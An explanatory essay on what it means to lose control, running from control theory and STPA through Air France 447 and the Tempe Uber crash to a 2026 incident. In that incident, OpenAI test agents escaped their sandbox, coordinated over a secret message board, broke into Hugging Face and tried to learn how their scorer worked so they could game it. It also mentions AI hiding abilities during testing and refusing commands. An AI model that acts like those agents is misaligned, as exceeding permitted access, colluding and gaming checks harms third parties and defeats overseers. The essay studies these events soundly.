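Suppose both variables start at 4 and the controller wants both at zero. A command of −10 takes the settling variable from 4 to 2 − 10 = −8, and the runaway variable from 4 to 8 − 10 = −2. A command of 4 then takes both to −4 + 4 = 0. One command can control two variables because they change at different rates.

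Now remove each connection in turn:

| Connections that work | B | AB | Rank | What an error of 1 in the disconnected variable becomes after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 2 | – |
| Settling variable only | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1,024 |
| Runaway variable only | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 | About 0.001 |

The rank falls from 2 to 1 in both cases, so the system is no longer controllable and the controller has formally lost control of part of it. But only the runaway variable looks out of control when disconnected. Control theorists distinguish the two cases with a weaker requirement called stabilisability. A system is stabilisable if commands can bring it to rest, which means that any part they cannot reach must die away by itself. This system is still stabilisable when the settling variable is disconnected, but not when the runaway one is.

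Which loss matters depends on the goal. If the goal is only to keep both variables near zero, the controller does not need the connection to the settling variable. If it has to hold the settling variable at 5, losing that connection is serious, even though the variable only drifts gradually down to zero.

The runaway variable also shows why a controller can lose control before any trouble is visible. If the connection breaks when the error is 0.001, the controller immediately loses the power to correct it, but the error takes ten steps to pass 1.

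The rank test doesn't account for limits on the size of a command. Suppose both connections work but no command can exceed 1 in either direction. When the runaway variable is at 0.9, the strongest correction takes it to 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, and further corrections can bring it to zero. At 1.1, the strongest correction takes it to 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, and it keeps growing. The rank is 2 in both cases, but the controller can't bring the variable back once it exceeds 1.

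Delay can have the same effect. An error of 0.1 that doubles at each step reaches 0.8 after three steps and 1.6 after four. A controller that acts within three steps can still correct it, but one that needs four steps to detect the error and respond will fail, even though its command is right. Separate tests of the sensor, decision rule and actuator might reveal no fault.

### Accidents as inadequate control

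Leveson applies this way of thinking to safety, arguing that accidents happen when a system does not adequately control component failures, outside disturbances or interactions between its parts. Engineers have often explained accidents instead as chains of failures, in which one broken part leads to another. A valve can be reliable by itself, but whether it is safe depends on what it is connected to. Leveson illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a gun, which is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but much less safe.

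Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It extends hazard analysis beyond component failures, as she explains in the *STPA Handbook*. A train with automatic doors can illustrate its four steps.

Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as injuries to passengers, and which states of the system could lead to them, such as a door closing on someone. Next they draw the control structure, showing who or what controls the doors and what feedback each controller gets. They then look for unsafe control actions, which take four forms:

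- The controller does not give a command that safety requires, such as reopening a door that is closing on a passenger.
- It gives an unsafe command, such as opening the doors between stations.
- It gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as reopening the door after it has crushed someone's hand.
- It stops a command too soon or continues it for too long, such as holding the door open for only part of the time a wheelchair user needs.

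Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. The sensor in the doorway might miss a thin strap, or the software might register the train as stopped while it is still moving. The door could injure someone even if every part worked as its designer specified.

Analysts using the method also look beyond the device. Leveson says the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* did not adequately control the escape of hot gas, but NASA had also mishandled evidence of seal erosion on earlier flights. Analysts who stopped at the seals would miss the feedback loop through which NASA should have used this evidence.

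Inadequate control is broader than loss of control. If the train's designers never put a sensor in the doorway, nobody had control of the door's effect on passengers, so nobody lost it when the first accident happened. Some controls don't need a feedback loop, such as an old railway signal Leveson describes, in which a weight pulled the arm to "stop" if the cable broke. An analyst can use STPA to find out what is missing from a system, but has to check the system's history to find out whether anyone had control and lost it.

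### Applying the method to AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA, which is based on the STAMP accident model, to list ways people could lose control of systems that contain AI. They studied one simple arrangement, in which humans control a process that includes an AI system, and only while the process is in operation. For each part of the control loop, they asked how AI could cause problems.

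Human controllers could be too slow to respond to a fast system, or could relax their precautions because no accident has happened yet. They could also be wrong about the AI's goals or abilities. They might overestimate it and rely on it for a task it cannot do, or underestimate it because it hid some of its abilities during testing. The AI could give them misleading information, or refuse a command by claiming that the person who gave it was an impostor.

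Barrett and colleagues tried out the list on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor chats and flag bomb threats. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged messages and can change the agent's instructions. They might miscalculate the agent's error rate from the samples, or add a keyword that unexpectedly makes it less accurate overall. Or the suspects might adopt a new code while the controllers wait for approval to update the agent, so that a correct update arrives too late.

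Barrett and colleagues found the list straightforward to use, and many of its entries applied to the invented case. This shows that the method can help people think of possible failures, but not how often those failures occur or whether the list is complete, which Barrett and colleagues do not claim. They did not compare their list with one made by another method, and they left out groups of AI agents, systems that modify themselves and the organisations above the human controllers. Their framework does not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and they leave open whether it could apply to AI with general or superhuman abilities.

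Two of their scenarios show how hard it can be to say what counts as a loss of control. In one, people recognise that they should switch an AI system off but are unwilling to, because they depend on it for revenue or essential services. They can still stop it, so by Dennett's definition they have not lost control, though they may lose it later if switching the system off becomes impossible. In the other, an AI system ignores a command because obeying it would make the process unsafe. The process stays within its safety limits, but the people who gave the command can't make the system obey. Defining loss of control as a breach of safety limits would miss this case.

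In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) later combined STPA with two related methods to study AI coding agents that a developer uses inside its own organisation. They found that a valid command to stop an agent could come too late because information reached the controller slowly or the organisation took too long to decide. Safeguards could also become unsuitable without breaking, for example when the developer replaced the AI model but kept monitoring designed for the old one.

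Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic company using public documents from AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and they say that other analysts could reasonably have produced a different set of hazards. Their findings are possibilities for developers to check against their own records. The findings include delays and outdated safeguards that would not appear in a list of broken parts, which answers the objection that this approach only redescribes broken parts in grander language.

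### Whose goal the loop serves

The feedback account fits devices and the sliding car equally well. Before the car reaches the ice, the driver has control and the passenger does not, because the passenger has no means of action. The driver loses control when steering stops affecting the car's path, because the action condition then fails.

A driver who takes a wrong exit is still in control if they notice the mistake at the next road sign and can turn back, because the feedback loop is still working. This case is slightly harder to classify because the driver had a false picture of the route, so the model condition might seem to fail. But regulation by feedback includes errors that the controller can detect and correct in time.

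The account is weaker on goals, because it doesn't specify who should set them. Ashby separates the regulator from a controller who sets its target, and shows that a perfect regulator gives that controller complete control of the outcome despite the disturbances. Suppose a tenant keeps a flat at 21 degrees until the landlord takes over the thermostat remotely and fixes it at 17. The thermostat holds the room at 17 as reliably as it held it at 21, and it meets all four of Leveson's conditions, even though the tenant no longer controls the temperature.

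If we treat the tenant as the controller, the tenant has lost control by losing the means of action. We can also treat the landlord as the controller, using the same mathematics. The landlord has then gained control, and the tenant's attempts to warm the room with an electric heater are disturbances. Virgo and colleagues accept something similar about their own theorem, in which an observer decides what the regulator is trying to do.

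Leveson's conditions also don't cover where a goal came from, so the hypnotised archer could meet all four. Chin and colleagues consider engineering definitions too narrow for governments and teachers, and add the ability to set goals as a requirement for control.

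## Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. A tenant whose landlord has fixed the thermostat at 17 degrees lacks control over the temperature, because the tenant can aim for 21 degrees but can't achieve it. A patient in a coma also lacks control, even in a room at exactly 21 degrees, because the patient can't aim for anything.

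In "Losing control when the conditions for control fail", the entity is whoever sets the goal, and the system is whatever the entity uses to achieve it. When a tenant sets a thermostat, the tenant is the entity, and the thermostat and boiler are the system. An entity can also be a company, or something as loose as the field of mathematics, which pursues mathematical truth although nobody formally gave it that goal. The entity and the system can overlap. A teacher who wants a class to learn fractions relies on worksheets and group exercises, but also on their own beliefs and temperament, so the teacher is also part of the system.

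Chin and colleagues ask whether somebody can get what they want, whereas we normally talk about somebody controlling something, such as a car. In their example, a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Their paper is a preprint, revised in July 2026, and seems to have no published responses yet.

### Attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions

Control can't require the ability to achieve every goal a person might set, because some goals, such as traveling faster than light, are impossible for everyone. Winning the lottery is physically possible, but nobody can do it reliably without cheating. What is attainable also depends on who is trying and when. Sending someone to the moon only became a plausible goal by the middle of the twentieth century.

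Chin and colleagues let the people who set a goal decide how reliably it must be achieved. An engineer may want a machine to work 95 per cent of the time, while a traveller may want to arrive barring extraordinary circumstances. Success by chance alone doesn't count as control, so Frankie, the baseball player who hit a home run with his eyes shut, was not in control of hitting it.

A goal is a foregone conclusion for someone who would reliably achieve it by doing nothing, such as a person who wants the sun to rise. The same goal can be a foregone conclusion for one person but not for another. A bus driver and a passenger both want the bus to stay in its lane, and it reliably does. This is a foregone conclusion for the passenger, because the bus would stay in its lane whatever the passenger did, but not for the driver, who has to steer to keep it there. The passenger does control a different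 goal, getting to work, because that depends on boarding the right bus.

Chin and colleagues allow a control loop to include decisions to do nothing, so Frankfurt's coasting driver, who does nothing while the car goes where the driver wants, is not a counterexample. The driver keeps watching the road, and if a child stepped out, doing nothing would no longer be safe. A safe journey is therefore not guaranteed, even if this one turns out to be uneventful.

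### Setting and changing goals

According to Chin and colleagues, an entity needs four things to be in control:

1. It must be able to set plausible goals and to change them.
2. Its system must have a working control loop.
3. The system must have requisite variety for the disturbances it faces.
4. The goals of any subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

To explain how people lose control, they describe how each of these conditions can fail. The feedback account covers the loop and requisite variety but has no equivalent of the other two conditions. Leveson requires a controller to have a goal, as a thermostat does, but doesn't require it to be able to choose that goal.

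Goals form a hierarchy. Catching a particular flight serves the goal of having a holiday, which serves the goal of being happy. Chin and colleagues call the highest goals ideals, and these explain why someone wants the rest. People add lower goals as they go along and replace those that fail. Someone who doesn't get one job can apply for another, or eventually give up looking and retire early.

In the worst case, an entity can't set any goals, like a patient in a coma or a government that can't meet because of a pandemic. A partial failure can get worse over time. Chin and colleagues describe a job-seeker who applies only for jobs they are completely unqualified for. They stay unemployed and may eventually become too poor to pursue even modest goals.

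An entity may also be unable to change a goal. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport could try another route or book a later flight. If they refuse to leave the planned route, they miss the flight and lose the holiday, failing at a more important goal because they did not change a minor one.

Changing goals can also be a failure. For example, a research community may drift from trying to publish good research to trying to publish as much as possible. Chin and colleagues say that control does not depend on whether goals are good. They object to the new goal because it no longer serves a higher goal.

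This account partly deals with the hypnotised archer. If she had promised to spend the afternoon with her children, the implanted intention to shoot keeps her from a more important goal, and she has lost some control. But a hypnotist who also replaced her ideals could leave her with a perfectly consistent hierarchy of goals. Chin and colleagues accept that people do not always consciously choose the beliefs and values behind their goals, so they can't say she lacks control just because she didn't choose hers. Fischer and Ravizza could say that she does not own the mechanism she acts from.

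### Failures of the loop and of variety

A loop can fail even when all its data are correct. In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, a bus company decides which routes to cut by looking at who uses its timetable app. Elderly passengers seldom use the app, so the company cuts routes they need. The company's sensing fails because it consistently misses these passengers.

In discussing requisite variety, Chin and colleagues distinguish between a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, and its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. Suppose a homeowner limits a powerful boiler to half its output to save fuel. In a blizzard the house gets cold, although the boiler could have kept it warm at full output. The homeowner can fix this by changing a setting, but would need a new boiler if this one were too small.

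### Subsystems with goals of their own

Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. They need to be aligned only where pursuing one affects the other. For example, a delivery driver's goal of learning the guitar after work doesn't need to align with the company's goals, because it makes no difference to them.

Suppose the driver instead steals the van and everything in it. Nothing is wrong with how the driver sees, decides or steers, and the driver is fully in control of the van. The company has lost control of its deliveries because of what the driver wants. An engineer could still treat the driver as a faulty part of the company's control loop.

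Goals can be misaligned even when everyone is honest. The company might pay a bonus for every parcel that the driver scans at the right address. A driver in a hurry can earn it by scanning the parcel and leaving it on the doorstep, even if someone then steals it. Two managers can also undo each other's work if one keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while the other keeps hiring to raise output. Even one person's goals can conflict over time. A farmer who eats all the stored grain to survive a famine will have none left to sow.

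A company can prevent some misalignment by giving its drivers stricter rules, but this reduces their effective variety. Suppose the drivers must deliver 100 parcels, and roadworks block the planned route to 10 of the addresses. If they must keep to the planned routes, they deliver 90. If they can go wherever they like, they can get round the roadworks, but some run private errands, so only 85 parcels arrive. A rule that permits detours only around roadworks might raise the total to 98.

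Chin and colleagues think such trade-offs are common but not universal, and that a company has to keep adjusting the balance as conditions change. They relate this to Di Nucci's control paradox, in which keeping control at one level means giving some up at another. In the example, the trade-off arises because the company has to enforce alignment. If the drivers cared about prompt delivery as much as the company does, it could let them choose their own routes and they might deliver all 100 parcels.

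### Being in control and being in control of a goal

Chin and colleagues use a function, f(g, s), to separate two possible meanings of "in control". Its value is "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise.

An entity is in control *of a goal* if it has at least one system available that gives "yes" for that goal. It is in control *without qualification* if every combination of goal and system that it actually chooses gives "yes". Suppose a traveller leaves home at seven in the morning and can get to the airport by car or by train:

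| Goal | By car | By train |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the 8 a.m. flight | No | No |
| Catch the 9 a.m. flight | No | Yes |
| Catch the 2 p.m. flight | Yes | Yes |

A traveller who sets out by car for the 9 a.m. flight is in control of catching that flight, because the train would get them there in time. But they are not in control without qualification, because they have chosen to drive and the car will arrive too late. If they switch to the 2 p.m. flight, they can keep driving and be in control in both senses.

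The unqualified definition has odd results if we take it literally. A patient in a coma chooses no combinations, so none of the patient's choices gives "no", and the patient counts as in control. To avoid this, Chin and colleagues need their separate requirement that the entity be able to set goals. A single choice that gives "no" would also put someone out of control, although Chin and colleagues say elsewhere that control comes in degrees. We could instead ask what proportion of someone's choices gives "yes", much as Shepherd counts the circumstances in which a plan succeeds.

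People could also count as being in control because they want very little, such as a prisoner whose only goal is to read the book in their cell. Chin and colleagues can reply that being in control without qualification implies that someone can set goals freely. But then we also have to consider the goals the prisoner could have chosen, and the function applies only to the goals they did choose.

### Losing control at one level and keeping it at another

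Someone can control a goal without controlling all the smaller goals that serve it. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* as an example. If the iceberg had ruptured only four of the ship's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments, but the ship could have stayed afloat. It ruptured five, and the crew lost control of the ship. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, though later than planned. The survivors lost control of when they arrived and what happened to their belongings, but they kept control of their more important goals of staying alive and getting to America.

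The reverse can also happen. The tourist who refuses to change route may drive perfectly to the airport and still miss the flight. They kept control of the car throughout, but at some point in the traffic they lost control of catching the flight.

Enough losses of control at a lower level can cause a loss of control at a higher level. A delivery company can cope with losing one van, but if an earthquake keeps most of its drivers at home, it loses control over whether parcels arrive on time. To know how serious a loss is, we therefore need to know which higher goals depend on what was lost and whether the entity can achieve them another way.

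### Losing control when nobody gains it

In discussions of AI, "loss of control" usually means losing control of an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that legislators, regulators and industry leaders now pay close attention to loss of control over advanced AI. Chin and colleagues are more concerned with whether people can still achieve what they care about. Disruptive AI can stop them from doing so even if it doesn't take control of anything.

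For example, AI makes it easy to fake evidence, but courts still need a lot of work to check it. If judges receive more fakes than they can check, they lose some control over whether they reach correct verdicts, although neither the software nor anyone else is running the court. A driver who skids on ice also loses control without anyone else gaining it. The idea that control can be lost this way is unusual only because people who worry about AI so often imagine a machine taking over.

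Chin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which people did exercises with an AI assistant, which the experimenters then took away without warning. In the fractions experiment, these people then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Because the experimenters assigned the assistant at random, using it probably caused much of the difference.

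The experiment measured control over one goal, solving fractions unaided. Someone who will always have an assistant may not need that ability. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about lighting a fire by rubbing sticks together, which few people can do now that they can buy matches. Losing the ability to solve fractions matters if the assistant becomes unavailable or starts making mistakes that the person can no longer detect.

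People could also gradually lose the ability to set goals. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity to set and pursue everything else we value, which is close to this definition of control. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) warn that no single change may look catastrophic. They recommend that organisations track how far the groups with the power to decide are still made up of humans, and assess whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. An organisation that could not restore it would have lost the ability to change one of its own goals, even if every decision so far had turned out well.

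### Whether ordinary failures count

Chin and colleagues conclude that people lose control all the time, such as when they miss trains, damage goods or lose elections. But by their own definition, someone can be in control of a goal and still fail to achieve it.

Suppose a commuter's morning routine gets her to the station in time for her train on 95 mornings out of 100. On the other five, something happens that she can't deal with quickly enough, such as a burst pipe or a closed road. If we apply the conditions for control to each morning separately, she lacked requisite variety on those five and so lost control each time. We could explain almost any failure this way, and her routine's reliability would no longer matter. If we apply the conditions to her mornings in general, she has enough variety and stays in control even when she misses a train. The definition fits the second approach,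 but counting missed trains as losses of control fits the first.

Chin and colleagues could reply that the commuter lost control of catching one train but kept control of getting to work. This reply is consistent, but it makes "losing control" of catching a single train mean little more than failing to catch it. She has a more serious problem if the road closes permanently and her routine gets her to the station on only 40 mornings out of 100.

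A government with an even chance of winning an election does not control the result, because it cannot reliably win. If it loses, it has therefore not lost control of the result, but once out of office it does lose control of other goals, such as raising pensions.

Becoming poor also counts as losing control, because someone who loses their savings can no longer achieve goals they could once afford. Chin and colleagues say that wealth gives people more variety and so lets them plausibly aim for more. Someone who was always poor lacks control of the same goals but hasn't lost it. Most people would say that the newly poor person has lost options or power, and would say they had lost control only if, for example, their debts kept growing. Chin and colleagues want to distinguish control from power and influence, but the difference is hard to see here. They can answer that they chose a broad definition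 because they want to know what people can no longer do, whatever we call it.

Chin and colleagues also treat a parliament that is deadlocked on one issue as having lost the ability to set goals in that area. This makes sense if the government had a majority last year and has since lost it. If the members have always been evenly split on the issue, however, the parliament never had that ability. A deadlock may also suit the half of the members who wanted to stop the bill. Chin and colleagues can accept this, since they insist on asking whose control is in question. They add that a deadlock can harm a government much more if it concerns something vital, such as a vote of confidence.

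### More than one diagnosis

Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the four conditions overlap. The tourist who won't leave the planned route has failed to change a goal. We could also say that the tourist made a bad decision, which is a failure of the control loop, or that keeping to the route was misaligned with having a holiday. These all describe the same mistake, so we can't judge how much control someone has lost by counting the failed conditions.

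In other cases, the descriptions refer to different causes. A seal on the space shuttle *Challenger* failed in the unusual cold on the morning of the launch. Chin and colleagues say we can see this as insufficient variety in the seal, or as misalignment between launching quickly and launching safely. Investigators found that pressure to fly 24 missions a year had contributed to unsafe launches. NASA could have prevented the accident by using a better seal or by waiting for warmer weather, so both explanations can be right.

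Chin and colleagues reply that the best diagnosis depends on whether we are asking what failed, why it failed or how to prevent it from happening again. This is reasonable for engineers who want to prevent another accident, but the two diagnoses put the loss of control at different times. If the problem was the seal, the crew lost control on the day of the launch. If it was misaligned goals, NASA began to lose control earlier, when it started to put its schedule ahead of safety warnings. Both dates can be correct, because NASA's control over whether it launched safely was different from the crew's control of the flight.

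## Losing control of machines

Flight recorders and computer logs let us date some losses of control to the day or the second, more precisely than we can date NASA's. These cases are therefore a harder test for the five accounts.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders in its final report (2012). At first, the autopilot was flying the aeroplane and two co-pilots were supervising it while the captain rested outside the cockpit. The co-pilots had control at this stage. At about 2:08 a.m. UTC, they used the autopilot to turn the aeroplane 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid bad weather.

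At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. One of the co-pilots took over and pulled the nose up. The aeroplane climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, which means its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot mostly kept it raised, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aeroplane hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

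The faulty speed readings do not explain why the crew failed to recover, since each display was wrong for about a minute at most and all three agreed again by about 2:11:06. The engines and control surfaces responded to the crew throughout the flight, but the crew never understood that they were stalling. The BEA thinks the pilot may have believed the aeroplane was going too fast, since he reduced thrust and tried to extend the speed brakes. At times, a display of suggested control inputs also indicated that he should raise the nose.

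The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed falls below 60 knots, the aeroplane's computers reject the measurements that trigger the warning, so the warning stopped as the stall got worse. At about 2:12:17, the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, but this made the measurements valid again and the warning came back.

The BEA says the crew first lost "cognitive control of the situation" and then physical control of the aeroplane. The reverse happens on ice, where the driver usually knows what is wrong but can't correct it. In terms of Leveson's conditions, the crew lost the ability to observe their speed at 2:10:05 and got it back within about a minute. During that minute, they also lost a correct model of what the aeroplane was doing and never regained it. They kept their means of action longer. At 2:10:49, the wings were under control and the nose was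 only about 6 degrees up, so a fairly gentle correction might have been enough. According to the BEA, by about 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

The other co-pilot had the best chance to intervene. He noticed the climb and told the pilot several times to descend. The BEA considers this advice imprecise but sufficient in the short term. At 2:11:37 he took over the controls, but the pilot took them back almost immediately. The captain returned five seconds later. He had not seen how the trouble began, and the aeroplane was already falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. By then the pilot had said, "I don't have control of the plane at all," which was nearly true, though he didn't know why.

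### The test car in Tempe

The crew of flight 447 knew that the autopilot had disconnected. In Tempe, Arizona, an automated system was still driving when one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing, and the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h).

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also designed the system not to use emergency braking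 just to soften an impact, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to brake instead. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was about 35 centimetres from Herzberg.

The system detected Herzberg but could not brake hard enough, and the operator, who could brake as hard as the car allowed, did not see her. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched both off for automated driving without fully replacing them.

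A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 60 metres to stop from 72 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 60 metres in about three seconds. The system first detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away. By this estimate, an attentive driver who noticed her only about three seconds before impact could still have stopped in time. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

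Before the crash, the operator controlled the car as long as she was ready to step in, like Frankfurt's coasting driver. The NTSB found that her phone distracted her throughout the trip, so she probably lost this control more than once. Each time she looked down for too long, she could no longer respond to the road, and she regained control when she looked up.

The same applies to meaningful human control. The car alone could not reliably track someone crossing the road, but the car and an attentive operator together could. It is less clear whether the operator satisfied the tracing condition. She had suitable training and knew how the system worked, so she may have satisfied it formally, but on Kozlovski's view she also needed a system that let her act on her responsibility.

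### Why supervisors stop paying attention

Even a well-trained supervisor finds it hard to watch a machine that seldom needs help. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including watching the machine. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens.

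The Tempe car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and the operator had put her phone by the centre console at the start of the trip, so tiredness from a long period of monitoring doesn't fully explain her distraction. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". Each time an operator looks away and nothing happens, she gets some evidence that looking away is safe, and she gets more of it in a more reliable car.

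As a result, a more reliable machine may not be any safer. Suppose a car needs help once in every 100 hours and its operator watches the road 95 per cent of the time. About once in 2,000 hours, the car will need help while the operator isn't watching. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, so it needs help only once in 1,000 hours. If the operator now watches the road only half the time, the car will still need help about once in 2,000 hours while the operator isn't watching.

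In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, except in special circumstances, people should use automated tools for high-stakes decisions only if the tools are significantly better than humans at the task. An imperfect tool needs a supervisor, but the supervisor will pay less attention if the tool is right most of the time.

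Bainbridge also noted that people lose skills they seldom use, and then need those skills when the automation fails in unusual conditions. Flight 447 fits this description, because neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flew the plane.

Companies can make inattention less dangerous. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to one operator in each test car less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise used two. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the person in that seat looks away for several seconds. In Tempe, however, several seconds would have been too long. Uber also improved the car's software. In the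 company's simulation of the crash, the new version started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact, without needing an operator to be watching.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The supervisors in the most recent case had days or weeks to act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in steps, with tools such as a web browser. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them on isolated virtual computers and had disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the agents could do.

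The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for each other during training and gained access to the internet | An internal team observed both kinds of activity in late May |
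| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal service that they shared | An alert led staff to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and regained access to the internet | Did not detect this until later |
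| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect this until later |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement and asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems | Received an alert, stopped the test and linked its agents to the break-in |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

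METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse most of this material. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of what OpenAI knew, and when, is the company's own.

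#### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected OpenAI's automatic scorer to check how they had produced them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores.

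Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that paused for this reason, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part. In Todd and Tognazzini's terms, the agent that paused was receptive to the reason against the attack, but reacted to it only until the other agent told it to go ahead.

#### What OpenAI could still control

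OpenAI had two kinds of control over the agents, which ended at different times. One was the ability to keep them off the internet, which it had lost by 26 May. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever had this ability, because the agents exploited weaknesses that may have existed for a long time. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, which suggests that the sandbox was secure enough for less capable agents. If so, OpenAI lost control in the same way as the archer who moved to a windy headland. The sandbox was as good as before, but the agents had become harder to contain. OpenAI regained some control when it rebuilt the shared service in early July, but had lost it again by 8 July.

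OpenAI also had the power to stop the test and seems to have kept that power throughout. It stopped the active runs on 20 July, soon after it began investigating the alert. This was 23 days after an earlier alert, on 27 June, which had led its staff to the message board. By 20 July, the attack on Hugging Face had largely wound down. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why. OpenAI took longer to shut down the model that had done most of the damage. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

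OpenAI therefore lacked an accurate understanding of what was happening more than it lacked ways to act. The team that saw the message board in May and the staff who responded in June each had important information. The people leading the response to the July outage did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. As with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapon, nobody had all the necessary understanding.

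Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI normally uses software to monitor the reasoning of many of its agents, but it had not done so for these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate was made in hindsight, and the alert in June did not lead anyone to stop the test. A newer rule may matter more. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

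Hugging Face also lost control of its servers on 11 July, when agents began to run their own commands on them. Control passed to the agents without Hugging Face's consent, as in a carjacking, whereas OpenAI lost control of its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

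### What AI researchers call loss of control

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its models are reaching a level "that could allow for real loss of control". It therefore seems to reserve the term "loss of control" for something worse. Other definitions would include the incident, and some would include much less serious events.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) find in Apollo Research's playbook on loss of control that the term's meaning varies even outside AI. For carmakers, it can mean a rotation that takes a car off the driver's intended path, such as a slide on ice. In aviation, it can mean a departure from the intended flight path, as on flight 447. These definitions compare what the machine does with what somebody intended. Many definitions for AI also consider whether people can regain control.

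The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries, counts a situation as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that the edition also separates active from passive loss. In active loss, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, perhaps because they trust the systems or face pressure from competitors, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee.

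In an active loss of control, people had a way to act, and the AI system has made it ineffective. In a passive loss, people could once observe and understand the system's decisions but no longer can, even if they can still switch it off. The section "Unnoticed failures, delegated control and control nobody had" discusses whether passive loss is really a loss.

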